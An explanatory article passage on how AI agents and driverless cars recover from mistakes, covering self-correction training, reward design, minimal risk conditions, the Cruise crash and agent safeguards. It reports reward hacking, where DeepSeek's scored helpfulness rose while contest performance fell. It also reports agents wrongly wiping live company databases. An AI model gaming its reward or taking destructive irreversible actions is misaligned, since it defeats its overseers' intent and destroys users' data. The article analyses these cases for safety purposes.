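| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every successful correction began with a wrong answer, so the examples never showed when to leave an answer alone. When the researchers added pairs of two right answers to the paired data, the model went to the other extreme, and its second attempts neither corrected wrong answers nor made right ones wrong. They call this shift to making few or no changes *behaviour collapse*.

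Covariate shift was another cause. The wrong answers in the training data came from the original model, and during fine-tuning the learner got better at correcting those but worse at correcting the answers it now wrote itself.

A coding experiment shows the same gap. A model fine-tuned on paired answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired by a model trained with SCoRe. When each model revised its own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The repair test, which is open-loop because its programs are fixed, did not detect this difference.

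### Rewarding the second attempt

Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers removes the covariate shift, but it does not prevent the model from collapsing into repeating its first answer. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by answering correctly at first and repeating that answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped changing its answers.

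SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would write. The model can then earn more only by improving its second answer. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, r₁ and r₂, and the second also earns a bonus:

Total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, for example, a model scores 3 points for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. If the whole total counted towards the first answer, a model could score higher by getting that answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. That apparently didn't happen, since first answers also improved.

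On mathematics problems, SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Revising its first answer lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model still failed to correct about 85% of its wrong first answers.

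The coding results show more real recovery, with the share of programs that went from wrong to right rising from 7.9% to 15.2%. However, Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, and the models date from 2024.

### Where "wait" comes from

The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that R1-Zero's use of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", increased five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and spiked after step 8,000. The paper describes this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. The developers also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, which may have contributed to the spike.

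*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was made, already used words of self-reflection in its answers. R1-Zero used them more often, but its answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of these cases. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, introduced the word in 13 of 14 models.

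In the OLMo-3 family, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training. One form of reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. In a test with planted arithmetic errors, that training made the model more likely to write words like "wait" after correct steps as well as after errors.

Models therefore usually learn the habit of visible self-correction from imitation, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it. The accuracy gains without "wait" also show that a model can improve greatly without this sign of self-correction. It may make fewer mistakes, or correct them using different words.

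### Recovery in long tool-using tasks

Agents have more chances to notice a mistake because their tools respond. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on a grid-crossing game called FrozenLake and on multi-turn programming, both of which allowed single steps to be scored. Both versions of the model continued from the same states, some of which followed a planted error.

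| Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a planted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed after the error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Tasks completed after the error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

This experiment helps distinguish making fewer mistakes from repairing more of them, which pass-or-fail scores do not. Reinforcement learning improved recovery from mistakes, while the average quality of individual steps stayed the same or fell slightly.

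Recovery takes extra turns, so the benefit depended on how many the agent had. In FrozenLake, the trained model solved 72.4% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts with the full number of turns, compared with 61.6% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7%, compared with 30.3% before. Varying the limit during training raised these scores to 73.5% and 37.6%, perhaps because early mistakes do more harm when the limit is tight.

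*ReflectPO* (2026) trains error recovery more directly. It generates new runs from states where earlier runs went wrong, using hints based on those mistakes, and reports better recovery on long tool-using tasks.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 natural, rather than planted, errors in runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The typical recovery took two steps, but one took 78. An agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on web tasks, although these recoveries are harder to confirm because the records of the runs lacked screenshots.

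Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show why the newer model recovered better.

Recovery also depends on whether the error is visible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made agents' tools fail once during a task. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked.

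Models that reason before acting detected the failures less often than their ordinary counterparts (by 9.3 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), but the two groups recovered about equally often. One possible reason is that practice on mathematics exposes a model to its own errors but not to tools that return false information.

### Sparse rewards and imperfect simulators

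A reward at the end of a long run contains little information. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 answers in a group fail 85% of the time. Every answer then has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A single score for a 60-turn run also does not show which turn caused the failure.

More frequent rewards help if they are accurate. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewards based on these values improved results when turns were limited. On a function-calling benchmark where they had no exact values, methods that estimate the value of each step did no better than a single reward at the end.

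Driving simulators add their own errors. The Waymo researchers had other vehicles replay their recorded movements, so those vehicles could not react when the policy's car departed from the recording. In 15 of the 40 failures they examined for the combined policy, another road user ran into the car because of such a departure. The simulator counted some crashes that an attentive driver might have avoided. A policy trained in it can also learn to stay close to the recording for reasons that don't exist on a real road.

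An agent trained on copies of websites or with simulated users has a similar problem. A copy of an online shop may never run out of stock or change its layout, so the agent gets no practice handling either.

### Rewards without the task

A policy can also earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The Tartu policies exploited their reward at traffic-light stop lines. DeepSeek's developers saw reward hacking when they used a second model to score answers for helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell.

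They therefore used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics and programming. They still needed learned reward models for general questions, because fixed rules can't be used to judge whether advice is good or an essay is persuasive. To limit reward hacking, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by DeepSeek-V3. When an answer cannot be checked, the reward therefore depends on another model's judgement. A fault that both models share can go unpenalized, just as a learner's mistakes can go uncorrected when the expert makes them too. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) likewise concludes that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without an outside check.

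### How much of an agent's training is imitation

Language models still learn mostly by imitation, as measured by the amount of text. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be about 210 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 27 trillion used to pretrain GLM-5. Later models may have had proportionally more reinforcement learning.

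Human writing contains few examples of authors correcting themselves, so the amount of it a model reads indicates little about how well the model recovers from errors. A model that practises on its own answers constantly encounters its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can also produce the missing examples of self-correction for other models to imitate. DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama learned to correct itself by imitating about 800,000 examples from R1's development, many of them containing written reasoning.

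In mathematics, programming and simulated driving, current agents can use the results of their own actions to learn part of how to recover from mistakes. Describing them as trained mainly by imitation is therefore no longer accurate if it means that they can learn recovery only from people. The description still fits a model that has only been pretrained, and it remains largely true for work whose results nobody can check.

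## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Shifted images, added noise and expert corrections all teach a policy how to return to a good state. They cannot help when no return is possible, as when a car has gone into a ditch or an agent has deleted the only copy of a file. In such cases the recoverability parameter, μ, is large, because even an expert who took over at once could not undo the damage. Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to avoid these mistakes, but the policy generally has to make some of them first, so it has to be trained in a simulator or on a copy of the real system.

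LeCun's formula, which treats every error as fatal, fits irreversible actions. If a run contains k of them and the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, the chance of avoiding irreparable damage is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With an ε of 1% and a run of 500 steps, only 0.7% of runs would avoid such damage if every step were irreversible, compared with 95% if only five were. In the five-step case, a check that stops nine in ten of the wrong irreversible actions raises the share to 99.5%, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

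### The minimal risk condition

Engineers plan for when a driverless car can no longer drive safely. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping makes sense because a car without control is unstable only while it is moving.

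J3016 calls for a fallback when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as a certain area or kind of weather. A system that works without a human backup must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. If a catastrophic failure disables the driving system, a simpler function of the vehicle can brake it to a stop in its path. The standard treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system capable of one may not be capable of the other. Similarly, a cloned policy can follow a lane well but be unable to return after leaving it.

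J3016 only defines terms, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes the fallback a condition of approval for fully automated vehicles. It also adds a third trigger, an accident involving the vehicle. The car must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should normally decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car needs about 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, and about 163 metres and 9 seconds from 130. The system therefore has to keep steering and watching the road for several seconds after something has gone wrong. The car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone.

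### Why stopping can be dangerous

The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt immediately. If the car halted in its lane, another vehicle could hit it from behind, and if the shuttle drove on to find a better place, it could hit someone it failed to detect. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of such conditions to suit different failures. But the system has to choose among them using sensors and software that may themselves be faulty.

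A stop that is safe for a driverless car's passengers can be dangerous for someone waiting for an ambulance, because the stationary car can block the way. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that NHTSA identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from the cars' makers.

Safety records can omit such stops. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two months earlier, SAE had pointed out that the draft would require manufacturers to report a car that failed to reach its safe state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

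### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to a consent order between NHTSA and Cruise, the taxi hit her, she fell underneath it, and it stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again.

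The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. The car began to pull over after its software classified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent later identified three errors that led the car to continue, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

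Pulling over can be sensible after a side impact in traffic, but it did serious harm here because the situation was different. Staying still would have been safer, even with all three errors. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software to keep them stationary in similar cases, according to Krisher (2023). The crash shows that a recovery action can be worse than no action when the system has misread its state. It is not an example of imitation error, since another driver caused the first impact and the later faults were in perception and in the choice of response.

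The European rules, which did not apply in San Francisco, might not have prevented the second movement. After an accident, a car must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until a check confirms that it is safe. A pullover could count as part of the manoeuvre rather than normal operation. That reading is harder to defend for automated valet parking, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that recognises damage to itself to go directly to the minimal risk condition.

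### Words and actions

A model can retract a mistake in its own text by writing a few more tokens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls a chatbot's failures informational and an agent's operational, because the effects of an agent's actions persist outside the conversation. The distinction is not always sharp, since an email is only text, but an agent cannot retract it once someone has read it.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, which it can restore only partially. Reading a file changes nothing in the world, and some actions can be reversed exactly. Others have no remedy, or none that is practical.

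The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its arguments and on what copies exist, so tools are hard to label in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated how reversible the actions of 536 tools are. For 118 of the 481 tools that allowed a comparison, their ratings differed from those implied by the tools' own annotations. Their ratings are uncertain too, since only 75 of 148 matched the ratings that one reviewer settled on with help from AI.

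### Two deleted databases

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database. The model reported the loss and said it was at fault. Backups restored only part of the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes a similar case in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised. Both accounts are news stories, so they are weaker evidence than the official record of the Cruise crash.

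A prompt and accurate report of the loss lets people stop other programs from writing to the damaged system and look for copies before anything overwrites them. An agent that concealed the loss or improvised a repair could destroy what was left. But the report does not restore what was lost, and a model can learn from human text to write a good apology without being able to repair the damage.

These errors also happen too fast for takeovers like those in HG-DAgger, because someone who isn't already watching can't read a command, understand it and intervene within nine seconds of its start. Such commands have to be checked before they run.

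### What each safeguard repairs

Developers use several safeguards against agents' mistakes, and they repair different things.

| Safeguard | The world | The history the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling back the environment | Restored, as far as the checkpoint covers it | Unchanged, and now partly out of date |
| Rolling back environment and context together | Restored to the same extent | Restored |
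| Restarting with a clean context | Unchanged | Cleared |
| Confirmation before an irreversible step | Unchanged, but may prevent damage | Unchanged |
| Stopping to ask | Unchanged, but prevents further damage by the agent | Unchanged until someone replies |

**Rollback** returns a system to a saved state, or *checkpoint*, and can restore only what the checkpoint contains. In tests with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on the saved state, later changes and the recovery method. For example, restoring an old version of a file may delete edits a colleague has made since the checkpoint. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. The ability to undo effects outside the system, such as a payment, is even rarer.

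Restoring the environment but not the agent's context creates a new mismatch between the two. If the agent's notes record that it created a table, and the rollback removes that table, its next command may rely on a table that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns about such stale notes. Restoring both returns the agent to the state where it made the mistake, with no record of having made it. If it goes wrong there 40% of the time, it will also go wrong on 40% of second attempts. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both but keeps a memory of the failed attempts.

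A clean context removes the earlier mistakes that can lead a model to make more through self-conditioning. This works well when the mistakes exist only in the text. When they have also changed the world, the new run starts with the damage but no explanation of it. The planning experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues showed that pointing out such an error helps more than hiding it, so a restarted agent should get an accurate description of what the previous run changed.

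Requiring confirmation is the best-measured safeguard. Waghmare and Sufi applied a program that requires approval for risky actions to 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these, they could trace a successful attack on the agent to a particular action. The program would have asked for approval of that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The program added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, or about one per 134 runs. With only 29 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. The test involved attacks rather than ordinary mistakes, and a request for approval prevents harm only if the person refuses.

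That person may not know enough to refuse. In the Claude Opus 5 incident, the agent had mistaken the live system for a test system, so a request to reset "the test database" would have looked reasonable. A useful request has to include facts that do not come from the agent, such as the database's address and the number of records it holds.

An agent can also rehearse a change on a copy first. In *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a test by PostgresAI, which sells database tools, models acting alone broke live databases 13 times. The company then had one model draft each change and rehearse it on cloned databases, a second model review the results, and an ordinary program apply the approved changes. This arrangement blocked 12 of 13 harms and approved 99.7% of safe changes. The company was testing its own design, so an outside test would be more convincing. A mistake that stays on the clone can be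 undone, but rehearsal can't reveal problems that occur only in the live system.

When an agent stops to ask, it leaves the world and its history as they are and gives someone else a chance to repair them. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an agent may make an unverified assumption at its second step and base every later step on it. Answering a question at that point takes one reply, which is far less work than taking over late in the run.

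### Whether an agent can pull over

An agent that has only read documents and written a draft can stop at any time, unlike a moving car, because files on a disk do not change while nobody acts. An agent managing something that needs constant attention, such as a trading position or an overloaded server, is more like the car, because the situation can get worse when nobody is in control.

Stopping can also do harm if the task is half finished. An agent may have switched off a firewall to install an update, or charged a customer without recording the order. The state in the middle is then worse than both the state before the task and the state after it. An agent that cannot undo its changes has to weigh the harm of stopping now, H, against the harm of a failed attempt to finish, F. If q is the chance that finishing goes wrong, and a finished task does no harm, then continuing is better when:

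q · F < H

Suppose a shop is offline while an agent moves its records to a new database. If the agent stops, the shop stays offline for two hours until a programmer arrives. If it continues and fails, repairs take 20 hours. It should therefore continue only if the chance of failure is below 10%.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that software agents make an error 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If every wrong step caused a failure, an agent with one step left should finish if its last step was right and stop if it was wrong. With ten steps left, even an agent that had made no mistakes would have a 26% chance of failure and should stop. This calculation overstates the risk, because many wrong steps are harmless or easy to repair, but it shows why it is a bad idea to continue right after an error.

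Task designers can make this choice easier by providing safe places to stop. Databases offer *transactions*, which apply a group of changes either completely or not at all, so an agent that stops partway through one leaves the data unchanged. When a transaction cannot cover the whole job, putting the irreversible step last also helps. An agent that copies the shop's records, checks the copy, switches the shop over and then deletes the old database can stop after any of the first three steps without losing data.
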